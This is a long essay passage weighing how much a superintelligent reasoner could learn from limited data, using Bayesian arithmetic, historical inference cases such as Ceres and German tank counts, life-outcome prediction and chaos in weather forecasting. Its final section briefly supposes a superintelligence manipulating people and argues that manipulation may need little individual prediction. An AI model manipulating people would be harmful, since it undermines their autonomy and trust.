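Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be "under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal took him to mean that a few frames would make these theories probable. Bayes' rule, written as a comparison of two theories, shows how far apart the two claims are. With R for relativity and N for Newton's theory,

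P(R | frames) / P(N | frames) = [P(R) / P(N)] × [P(frames | R) / P(frames | N)]

The ratio after the frames equals the ratio of the priors times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each theory made the frames.

For a falling apple, the likelihood ratio between Newton's gravity and general relativity is almost exactly 1. At the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by something like one part in a billion, or about a nanometre over a one-metre drop. Even if the machine knew everything else about the scene and could measure the apple's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, with independent errors each time, it would need about 14 billion measurements to gain one bit of evidence for either theory.

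Both theories can become much more probable without the ratio between their probabilities changing. Suppose the machine starts by giving Newton's theory a probability of one in a million and relativity one in a billion. The frames then rule out so many theories in which apples hover or drift upwards that both become a thousand times more probable. Newton's theory is now at one in a thousand and relativity at one in a million, so relativity is still a thousand times less probable.

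Whether relativity is "under consideration" therefore depends mostly on the prior. A mind that had explored enough mathematics might already be considering it before seeing any footage. Yudkowsky's claim may well be true in this sense, but the footage of the apple would have little to do with why.

The prior is also in dispute. Newton's law is one short formula, whereas Einstein's equations become very long when written out in full. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the equations are short for anyone who knows curved geometry, and that a theory can be simple to state but hard to calculate with. Solomonoff's weights depend only on the length of the statement. If relativity took 100 bits more to state than Newton's theory, it would start with about 10³⁰ times less weight, and three frames would not make up the difference.

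The observations that favoured relativity came from astronomy. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), the theory explained a known discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit (titotal gives 38). It also predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919.

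Physicists face the same difficulty today with quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile relativity with quantum physics. They have several candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental results that would let them choose one. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another in an 83-page preprint, on which he had worked extensively with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the proposal reproduces the known formula for the entropy of black holes, and that reactions were mixed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which had supplied the computing power, praised the perseverance behind it. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". The Science 2.0 article, written by a theoretical physicist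 a few days earlier, argued that any such candidate "still has to face data nobody has taken yet". Even if AI can produce more good theories, physicists still need that data to test them.

### A kilobyte of physics and megabytes of pictures

Some of titotal's critics thought he had treated the superintelligence too much like a clever physics student, and proposed counting bits instead. The basic equations of relativity and quantum physics might take less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 bits, while a few pictures can hold several megabytes. If each bit could halve the remaining probability, the pictures would contain far more than enough information to single out the right laws.

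The equations alone don't predict any picture, though. To produce these particular frames from the laws of physics, a program also has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera, which together probably take many more bits than the laws. A program with cruder physics, in which a red ball simply moves down the screen faster and faster, could be shorter overall and so have more weight. Defenders of the argument guess that about a megabyte would be enough for the additions, but nobody has written the full program.

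Most of the megabytes also record details on which the rival theories agree. The spots on the apple's skin may take thousands of bits to describe, but they take the same number under Newton's theory as under Einstein's, so they don't help decide between the two. titotal makes a similar point with the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on.

Light may offer a better route than gravity from an apple to relativity. The picture also shows colours, shadows and perhaps light bending through drops of water. Historically, the laws of electricity and light led to special relativity, Einstein's theory of space and time without gravity, and general relativity grew out of that. A reasoner with enough computing power could also ask which universes would contain apples. Apples depend on chemistry, and a world that followed only Newton's mechanics might not have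 any. Yudkowsky imagined a similar process at the theoretical limit, where a reasoner with infinite computing power simulates every universe with simple laws and keeps those that match the data.

I find no such route in an ordinary webcam's output.

The camera reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. This loses the fine detail of the spectrum, which physicists used to learn about atoms. The picture also may not show a real apple. At the end of his essay, titotal revealed that software had generated both of his example images, and that the code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. One answer is that somebody must have made the images, and relatively few possible universes contain people who make pictures of apples. But only a reasoner that can survey possible universes could use this argument, and no machine has the computing power to do so.

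Even finding the picture in the data can be hard. Repetition reduced the information in Yudkowsky's star message, but the scientists also used it to find where each row began. Ordinary video files are compressed, which removes most of that repetition. This matters less in practice, because engineers who wanted a machine to learn from a webcam could give it uncompressed pixels.

Another objection is that a reasoner with no knowledge couldn't extract the information even if the frames contained it. A map of several hundred cities determines the shortest route through all of them, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. Learners cope with hard problems by reusing what they already know. A child who has memorised the multiplication table, for example, can use it to multiply large numbers. On this view, intelligence consists largely of such stored concepts, which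 a learner has to build in order, from a lot of data. A superintelligent mind that knew nothing about the world would then be impossible. A designer could build the concepts in from the start, but would have had to learn them first.

This is a good argument against a blank superintelligence, but it doesn't show how much data the concepts require. Approximate methods can find routes through millions of cities that are within 2 or 3% of the shortest, so a problem that is hopeless to solve exactly may be easy to solve well enough. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which suggests that people inherit a fairly compact head start, although a cell needs more than its genome to build a brain. A real machine also doesn't have to start from nothing, because people could give it a library.

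### Two learners and a billion hypotheses

A better reasoner can need fewer observations even if the apple is a poor example. Suppose there are a billion equally likely hypotheses and each observation answers one yes-or-no question. A learner who removes half of the remaining hypotheses each time needs 30 observations, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A learner who removes only a quarter needs about 72. In general, if a learner removes a share f each time, the number needed is

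n = log(1,000,000,000) / log(1 / (1 − f))

| Share of hypotheses removed each time | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 72 |
| 1/10 | 197 |
| 1/100 | 2,062 |

The learner who removes a quarter always needs about 2.4 times as many observations as the one who removes half, however many hypotheses there are. Whether this matters depends on how quickly observations arrive. If a camera supplies thirty observations a second, the faster learner finishes in one second and the slower in 2.4. If the observations came ten years apart, like the grids in the story, the slower learner would finish 420 years later than the faster one.

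No learner can expect to do better than 30, so the possible advantage depends on how wasteful the weaker learner is. Yudkowsky in effect places people far down the table. The arithmetic can't show whether he is right, but it does show that the best learner can have a very large advantage over a poor one despite this limit.

The slower learner might also catch up without new data. He failed to rule out some hypotheses that the observations contradicted, and he can still find them if he kept his records. But if all the remaining hypotheses predict the same observations, as Newton's and Einstein's theories practically do for the apple, neither learner can rule any of them out.

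### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can make a historical discovery from what people knew at the time. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose a past breakthrough that the system has not seen. The system would receive only the knowledge available up to that breakthrough, which it could train on and consult again during the test.

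Michael Hla tried a small version in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of pre-1900 text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* He also built *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size with a later cut-off. Its training texts covered Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, a forerunner of special relativity, but not Einstein's work.

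Hla trained the 1900 model further on physics texts, then used rewards to train it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. These included radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But the project failed to discover relativity or quantum physics independently, according to Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a Croatian article on the limits of AI in science.

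It is easier to explain an anomaly that somebody has pointed out than to know which anomalies matter. If a tester picks the three most important puzzles out of 1,000, the choice alone can convey about 27 bits of information that physicists in 1900 did not have.

The failure is weak evidence about what the old texts contain, because the models are weak. *Introducing talkie* describes a model about four times the size of Hla's models, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Its makers know of no larger model of this kind. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, versions of Talkie scored 20 and 23 on knowledge questions, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98. Talkie could not be used for the relativity test, because people had been writing about relativity for years by 1931.

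If a model did succeed, sceptics would ask whether later knowledge had leaked into its training, perhaps through a misdated book or a modern preface. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cut-offs. Hla's basic 1900 model needed 1.46 bits per byte for the earlier text and 2.04 for the later. We would expect such a gap if little had leaked, but a few stray pages about relativity would hardly change the average.

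Disguising the question doesn't reliably stop a modern model from recognizing the theory either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival theories and asked which one was a reinterpretation. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers had replaced them. But it still identified relativity every time, because it could recognize the theory from the algebra. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, describes testing AI systems in invented universes instead, where remembering our physics helps less.

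A clean success would show that a machine could reach Einstein's theory from the physics of his day, but not that three frames are enough, because a library of old books contains the results of thousands of experiments.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail for a different reason. Newton's theory fitted the data of the time extremely well, and astronomers had blamed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce, and would probably have proposed an extra planet too. Einstein started by imagining a person in free fall, who would feel no weight, and concluded that nobody inside a closed lift could tell gravity from acceleration. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes a language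 model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts that it would think of them.

Zahavy offers an argument, not an experiment, but the history he relies on supports Yudkowsky in one respect, because Einstein arrived at the right theory when the data barely favoured it. Einstein even started from the ambiguity that titotal raised against the apple example, that an object would appear to fall the same way inside an accelerating spaceship. But he also knew the laws of electricity and light, which others had spent decades establishing by experiment, and the eclipse measurements that supported his prediction came four years after he completed the theory.

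## Hidden quantities that better reasoning did recover, and some it did not

People have sometimes worked out a quantity nobody had measured, using observations their rivals also had. These cases are better evidence about cognitive advantage than the falling apple, because people could later check the answers.

### The orbit of Ceres

On 1 January 1801 the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi, in Palermo, noticed a faint point of light that shifted against the stars from night to night. He recorded its position nineteen times before illness, bad weather and the approaching Sun stopped him on 11 February. He named the object Ceres. When it emerged from the Sun's glare months later, nobody knew where to look for it.

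Each sighting consisted of two angles, a longitude and a latitude on the sky, with no distance. According to *Statistical and Numerical Study of Asteroid Orbital Uncertainty* (2013), the sightings covered an arc of only 3 degrees. Seen from the Sun, Ceres had moved about 9 degrees, or one fortieth of its orbit. Merz (1906) reports that Piazzi, Wilhelm Olbers and Johann Burckhardt tried and failed to calculate the orbit from these sightings. By August several astronomers had begun to think that Ceres did not exist, according to MacTutor's *The Missing Planet*.

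Carl Friedrich Gauss, a 24-year-old mathematician, succeeded with the same sightings. An orbit has six unknown numbers: two for the size and shape of the ellipse, three for its orientation and one for where the body is at a given time. Three sightings supply six angles, which is enough in principle, but the equations were hard to solve. *200 years of least squares method* (Abdulle and Wanner, 2002) explains that astronomers already knew how to calculate an orbit from two complete positions in space, but Piazzi had recorded only directions.

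Gauss assumed that Ceres obeyed Kepler's laws, under which planets move on ellipses around the Sun at speeds that depend on their distance from it. He also knew where the Earth had been on each date. He started with the directions in which Ceres was seen on 2 January, 22 January and 11 February, and reduced the problem to a complicated equation that he could solve to find two of its positions. He then checked the resulting orbit against the other sixteen sightings and repeated the calculation with different dates.

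Gauss published his first solution in September and kept improving it until December. In his final orbit, Ceres was on average 2.76 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and took 4.6 years to go round. According to *Die Wiederauffindung der Ceres 1801* (Brosche, 2002), the astronomer Franz Xaver von Zach first saw Ceres on 7 December and confirmed the sighting on 31 December. Gauss's prediction was right to within 0.1 degrees, a fifth of the width of the full Moon.

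Several able astronomers had the same data and only Gauss found the answer, which makes this an unusually clear case of cognitive advantage. Abdulle and Wanner attribute his success to assuming only Kepler's laws, whereas some of his rivals had tried circles or parabolas. They add that, contrary to the common story, Gauss did not use least squares, which chooses the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, until he had more sightings. When they applied least squares to Piazzi's nineteen sightings on a computer, they got an orbit 0.8% larger than Gauss's and somewhat rounder. The sightings left some doubt about the exact orbit, but Gauss only had to predict where Ceres would be a few months later.

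He also relied heavily on earlier data. Kepler had worked out his laws from decades of measurements by Tycho Brahe. Without those laws, countless paths would have fitted the same three directions.

### Counting tanks from their serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making. They had extrapolated from prewar factory capacity, questioned prisoners and read secret reports, but the resulting estimates were poor and contradictory. In 1943, British and American analysts turned to the serial numbers on captured equipment (Simon, 2023, *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*). German manufacturers stamped these numbers on engines, gearboxes and other parts to keep track of spares and trace defects.

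Suppose that a fleet has tanks numbered from 1 upwards without gaps, and that every tank is equally likely to fall into Allied hands. Five captured tanks have the numbers 31, 68, 92, 117 and 140. There must be at least 140 tanks, but it would be a coincidence if the Allies had captured the very last one. The unseen numbers below 140 fall into five gaps, of 30, 36, 23, 24 and 22, which average 27. The gap above 140 should be about as long as the others, so the best estimate is 140 + 27 = 167. In general, with m for the largest number and k for the number of tanks captured,

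estimated total = m + m/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) applies the same argument to a searcher following a smell, who must estimate the smell's strength at its source from the highest concentration encountered so far.

A less careful analyst might double the average serial number and subtract one, which gives 178 here. That method is also right on average, but for a large fleet it needs about twelve captured tanks to be as precise as the formula is with five, and about 147 to match the formula with twenty. The statistician Leo Goodman showed that no other estimate that is right on average varies less from sample to sample than the formula's.

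Even so, five tanks leave a lot of uncertainty. If the true total were 255, all five numbers would be 140 or lower about one time in twenty, so the analyst can't safely rule out totals from 140 to about 255. Simon recommends calculating a probability for every possible total, which also lets an analyst include prior knowledge, such as how much steel the factories could obtain.

After the war, the Allies could compare their estimates with German production records:

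| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, but the other two were within 10%. Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times the true figure. The analysts had extra data as well as a better method, because people had copied serial numbers from captured tanks and repair records. But the soldiers who captured those tanks saw the numbers too, and did not learn from them how many more tanks there were.

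On the real tanks, gearbox numbers ran in unbroken sequences, but the makers had divided chassis numbers into blocks for different models, with gaps between them. Putting the largest chassis number into the formula would therefore have counted tanks that did not exist. The largest number alone is also misleading if the numbering starts at an unknown point. For that case, *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives an estimate from the spread between the smallest and largest numbers, which gives about 163 for the five tanks above.

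Another estimate used 64 road wheels from only two tanks. Analysts used the markings on the wheels to work out how many moulds the Germans were using. British wheel makers then told them how many wheels that many moulds could produce, which the analysts could not have worked out from the markings alone. They estimated that Germany had made 270 tanks in February 1944. German records showed 276.

The formula also relies on every tank being equally likely to be captured. If the newest tanks had not yet reached the front, the largest captured number would be too low, and analysts might not have been able to tell from the list of numbers. The serial numbers were informative only because their makers had not expected an enemy to use them this way. Germany could have defeated the method by drawing the numbers at random from a very large range.

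### Neptune and Vulcan

In the decades after its discovery in 1781, Uranus strayed from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and that Newton's law of gravity was right, though some suspected the law might fail so far from the Sun. He worked out where the planet would have to be to account for the errors. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

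Le Verrier was less successful with the rest of Neptune's orbit. He had to guess its distance before he could calculate, and he began with the Titius–Bode rule, a number pattern that fitted the known planets. The rule had put a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where Piazzi found Ceres. For the planet beyond Uranus it gives 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but Neptune is only 30.1 times as far away. Le Verrier's final orbit was too large, and he made the planet about twice as heavy as it is. These errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet farther away can pull on Uranus much as a lighter, closer one does. Uranus's motion showed Neptune's direction more clearly than its distance, because Uranus had sped up while approaching Neptune and slowed down after passing it.

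He then studied Mercury, whose elongated orbit slowly turns around the Sun. In 1859 he reported that the orbit turned slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. General relativity later explained the discrepancy, which is 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet closer to the Sun or a group of smaller bodies. A country doctor soon reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him and named the planet Vulcan.

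Vulcan doesn't exist. Le Verrier's reasoning was no worse than before, but his method could not distinguish a hidden body from a wrong law. In both cases he started from

unexplained motion = pull of unseen bodies + error in the assumed law

An astronomer who observes only the left-hand side can divide it between the two terms on the right in many ways. A planet at half Mercury's distance from the Sun would produce the extra 43 arcseconds if it had roughly one and a half times Mercury's mass, and a planet at a quarter of the distance would need roughly nine times Mercury's mass. No planet is needed if gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, as the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed in 1894. Better measurements of the turning would have made the 43 more precise without showing which explanation was right. Because the turning is steady, astronomers also couldn't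 use it to work out where in its orbit Vulcan might be on a given night.

Other kinds of observation could distinguish between the explanations for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched near the Sun during eclipses and found no planet. Hall's altered law of gravity would also have made the Moon's orbit rotate, and measurements of the Moon ruled it out. In 1915, general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without any hidden mass.

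A better reasoner in 1859 might have taken more seriously the possibility that Newton's law was wrong. But the law had passed a severe test only thirteen years earlier, so a hidden planet was a sensible guess. No one could have known from Mercury's motion alone that the guess was mistaken.

### Signals that people do not see

Gauss and Le Verrier wrote down the link between what they saw and what they wanted to know. A neural network can learn such a link from examples even if nobody can say what it is. Eye doctors see no difference between men and women in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a network trained on many such photographs could tell a patient's sex from them. Given photographs of one man and one woman chosen at random, it correctly told which was which 97% of the time.

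The network's answers are easy to check because each patient's sex is in the medical record, but a high score can mislead. If a clinic for men used a different camera, for example, a network could learn to recognise the camera. Tests on new patients from the same clinic would not reveal this, but tests elsewhere might. A later network was right about 87% of the time on people from the database used to train it and about 79% on an outside group. The drop suggests that part of its skill depended on the original database, though 79% is far above chance. The network also did worse when disease had damaged the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, which suggests that some of the signal is there.

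Photographs can also reveal where they were taken. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, users found that it could often name the location of an ordinary outdoor picture from the plants, road markings and buildings. Skilled players of location-guessing games can do this too, so the model's advantage is greater over most people than over experts. The model can also get the answer without using the scene if the file contains GPS coordinates, the same picture is online, or the model already has the user's home location. A fair test therefore needs new photographs with the metadata removed. It also needs a count of failures, because people tend to share only the most impressive guesses.

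In 2026 an economics blogger proposed the name "cloud laws" for causal patterns like these, which technology can exploit but which are too diffuse and complex for a person to grasp or explain. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the rules. He suggests that economics, politics, plasma and turbulent air may contain similar patterns. He attributes machines' advantage to their ability to hold huge amounts of data in working memory, and thinks it could exist even if they never become much better than people at ordinary scientific reasoning.

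The retinal results show that specialists can overlook a real and useful pattern. But language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and many other fields have no comparable data. A law that nobody can state is also harder to trust in new conditions. Astronomers could see from Kepler's laws why an orbit should continue as before, but a doctor using a network that recognises sex from retinal images has to test it again whenever the cameras or the patients change.

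### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge was a good place to look for any cloud laws that govern the course of people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, which used a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned their parents, carers and teachers, and later the children themselves, at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it suffered.

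The researchers received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and the organisers kept the rest for testing. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine learning. The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

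Salganik and colleagues also built a simple regression with four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the same outcome at age 9, or something close to it. The best entries beat this model only slightly, and many did worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the truth, so combining them helped little. All the teams did well on children near the average and badly on those with unusually high or low grades.

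*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the R² values for eviction and layoff are hard to compare, because 6% of the training families had been evicted while 21% had a carer who had been laid off. Suppose a model correctly picked out a tenth of families with a 30% risk of eviction, while the rest had a risk of about 3%. Its R² would be only 0.11, yet a housing charity could use it to decide whom to help first. The low scores mean that nobody could confidently predict what would happen to a particular family, but they don't rule out useful differences in risk.

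Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables. A better reasoner could not remove errors caused by luck after age 9, but it might remove errors caused by poor use of the 12,942 variables.

### Bella, Charles and the missing half of the answer

Two of the organisers, Ian Lundberg and Matthew Salganik, joined other researchers to look into this by talking to the families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 families, mostly choosing children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

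prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error here is how much grades differ among children with identical answers on all 12,942 variables. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the average grade of those children.

The interviews revealed many reasons for the first kind. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey the models could use, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the term that counted he was working in the basement and often played video games instead. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

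Other causes already existed by age 9 but were not recorded in the survey. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents helped to find her a better school. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available. She later described fights and being thrown out of the house, so her situation was different from that of most children who gave the same answer.

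These stories are suggestive, but people can easily find a reason for bad grades once they know about them. The researchers reduced this risk by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades, although the families knew them. An interview also cannot show that Charles would have got 3.15 upstairs.

Learning error must also have been large. Even if every variable had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts know enough about the course of life to narrow the model much further.

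They conclude that both kinds of error were present but give no figure for either, so we can't tell from the Challenge how close its 160 teams came to the limit. The teams all made similar errors, but this is weaker evidence that they were near the limit than it seems, because they all had the same small training sample. A reasoner that knew much more about other children might have done better with the same file, though it could not have known about Bella's father.

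More data would not automatically help, either. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. More questions about each family would reduce irreducible error, but they would also multiply the possible combinations of answers, so learning error may rise. A richer kind of record could help more than further survey questions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and found that language models could predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This is some evidence that people's own words carry information that tick-box answers leave out, but it comes from one generation in one country, and cognitive ability is steadier than one term's grades.

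### What the successful reasoners already knew

These results seem to depend more on how much had to be worked out than on the amount of data. Gauss had 38 angles, while the Challenge teams had millions of answers. But Gauss had only six numbers to find, because Kepler's laws already described how those numbers produced the angles. The tank analysts had one number to find. The Challenge teams had to discover which of thousands of variables mattered, and how, while making their predictions.

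The link between the available data and the hidden quantity also has to last. Kepler's laws still described the motion of Ceres after Piazzi lost sight of it. In the Challenge, six years passed between a child's last survey answers and the outcomes at 15. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, suggests this gap as one reason for the poor results, since machine learning works best when the future resembles the past. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the outcome comes only a day or so after the data, or when one earlier measurement largely determines it.

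A reasoner can sometimes find the link for itself, as the retinal networks did, if it has enough examples with known answers. Le Verrier had no such examples for Mercury, only a law that had worked for every other planet. He could not have learned from Mercury's orbit alone that the law failed there.

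## Forecasting: errors that grow, and how close people are to the limit

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to forecast six years ahead. Forecasts nearly always become less accurate as the gap grows, and for some systems mathematicians can calculate how quickly accuracy falls. This calculation is one of the best arguments for expecting little from superintelligence, but it doesn't show how close people already are to the limit of what can be predicted.

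### How a small error grows

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The usual example is the weather. Two days that look identical on every instrument can lead to different weather two weeks later, because the instruments missed some slight difference between them. If errors double every d days, an error that starts at e₀ grows after t days to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

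A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some size E. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the forecast horizon:

T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

Suppose that errors double every two days, that a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and that a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the horizon is ten days. With thermometers a thousand times as precise, the error would start at 0.0001 degrees and take about fifteen doublings, or 30 days, to reach 3.2 degrees. The thousandfold improvement adds 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another 20. To forecast 100 days ahead, the forecaster would need instruments 35 trillion times as precise as the first ones.

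A forecaster loses one bit of information about the state of the atmosphere every two days, so each extra bit of measurement extends the forecast by two days. Better reasoning can help by combining many rough readings into a more accurate estimate of the starting state, but the forecast range still grows only with the logarithm of that accuracy. Getting an estimate twice as accurate from the same thermometers would extend the forecast by two days.

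Heninger and Johnson base their case for low ceilings on this formula. They argue that a chaotic system offers diminishing returns to intelligence, because a reasoner who can't predict the system can't plan around it either. They say weather simulations are useful for about ten days ahead, after which historical averages for the place give better forecasts. They also note that forecasts have improved roughly linearly over the years. They guess that forecasters have been using exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day of forecast.

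### Why the atmosphere may be less generous

The formula assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate, but small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form in an hour, while a large storm system takes days. An error too small for any instrument to detect may therefore grow quickly at first and then spread to larger features.

Suppose that halving the size of the smallest features instruments can measure adds four days to a forecast. The next halving adds two days, because the newly visible features change twice as fast, and the one after that adds one. The total gain is 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which never reaches eight days however fine the instruments become, whereas under the simple formula enough precision could extend a forecast to any horizon.

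The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the best-known argument that growing errors limit weather forecasts in 1969, and meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a cruder estimate from 1966, when Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from there. Critics later pointed out that Lorenz's model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, and Lorenz accepted this.

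More detailed models have given only slightly longer limits. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical starting states. The difference between the two runs stopped growing by day 17 in the middle latitudes, but kept growing for more than 20 days in the tropics.

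### Weather forecasts made with hindsight

Machine-learned weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be forecast. GraphCast, one of the best known, was trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015 and forecasts in six-hour steps. Vonich and Hakim used it to test whether any starting state would have led to a good forecast a month ahead.

For each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they ran GraphCast from the standard record of the atmosphere at that moment and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. They repeated this hundreds of times, beginning with the first two days of the forecast and gradually including later days.

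Altering the starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers extended the procedure to 32 days. By a common standard, those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they still had detectable skill at 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the typical errors in such records, so the altered states were plausible descriptions of the atmosphere on those days.

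GraphCast is itself chaotic. When the researchers started it twice from nearly the same state, the difference between the runs doubled about once a day. At that rate, an error would grow a billionfold in 30 days. They needed more precise arithmetic to get beyond 14 days, as the formula would lead us to expect.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the procedure used the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. A forecaster could apply the average of all 732 changes in advance, but this reduced the error by only 1 or 2%. Nearly all the gain came from changes specific to each day, and one day's changes were a poor guide to those needed two or three days later.

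The altered states may also have been compensating for faults in GraphCast. If they were just closer to the truth, they should have helped any good model. Vonich and Hakim tried them in Pangu-Weather, which has a different design, and the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the altered information, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

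Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by leaving the recorded starting state alone and making small changes to GraphCast's internal numbers instead. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, and mixtures of the two kinds of change worked about equally well. They therefore could not tell from the improvement where the original error had come from, a problem Le Verrier also had with Mercury's unexplained motion.

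They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. The procedure could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise it had to change GraphCast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The resulting starting states may be better estimates of the real atmosphere, since a change that helps two very different models is less likely to be compensating for one model's faults.

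These experiments weaken the case for a fixed two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large ones, in which case large-scale weather could be predictable for a month or more. GraphCast can't settle this, because the version they used divides the world into cells about 110 kilometres wide and doesn't represent thunderclouds. Even if they are right, a forecaster would have to find the right starting state using only earlier observations, and Vonich and Hakim have no method for this.

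### Predicting and steering people

Heninger and Johnson extend the argument from the weather to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. No one yet knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. They infer that even a superintelligence might find people hard to manipulate, since manipulation is easier for someone who knows how the target will respond.

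They accept that chaos leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The statistics of a chaotic system are often stable even when its path is unpredictable, and a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. There are exceptions, such as systems whose statistics also drift unpredictably.

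Manipulation may need less prediction than this argument assumes. A fundraiser approaching 1,000 people can use group statistics to choose the script that makes more of them give money, without knowing which of them will give.

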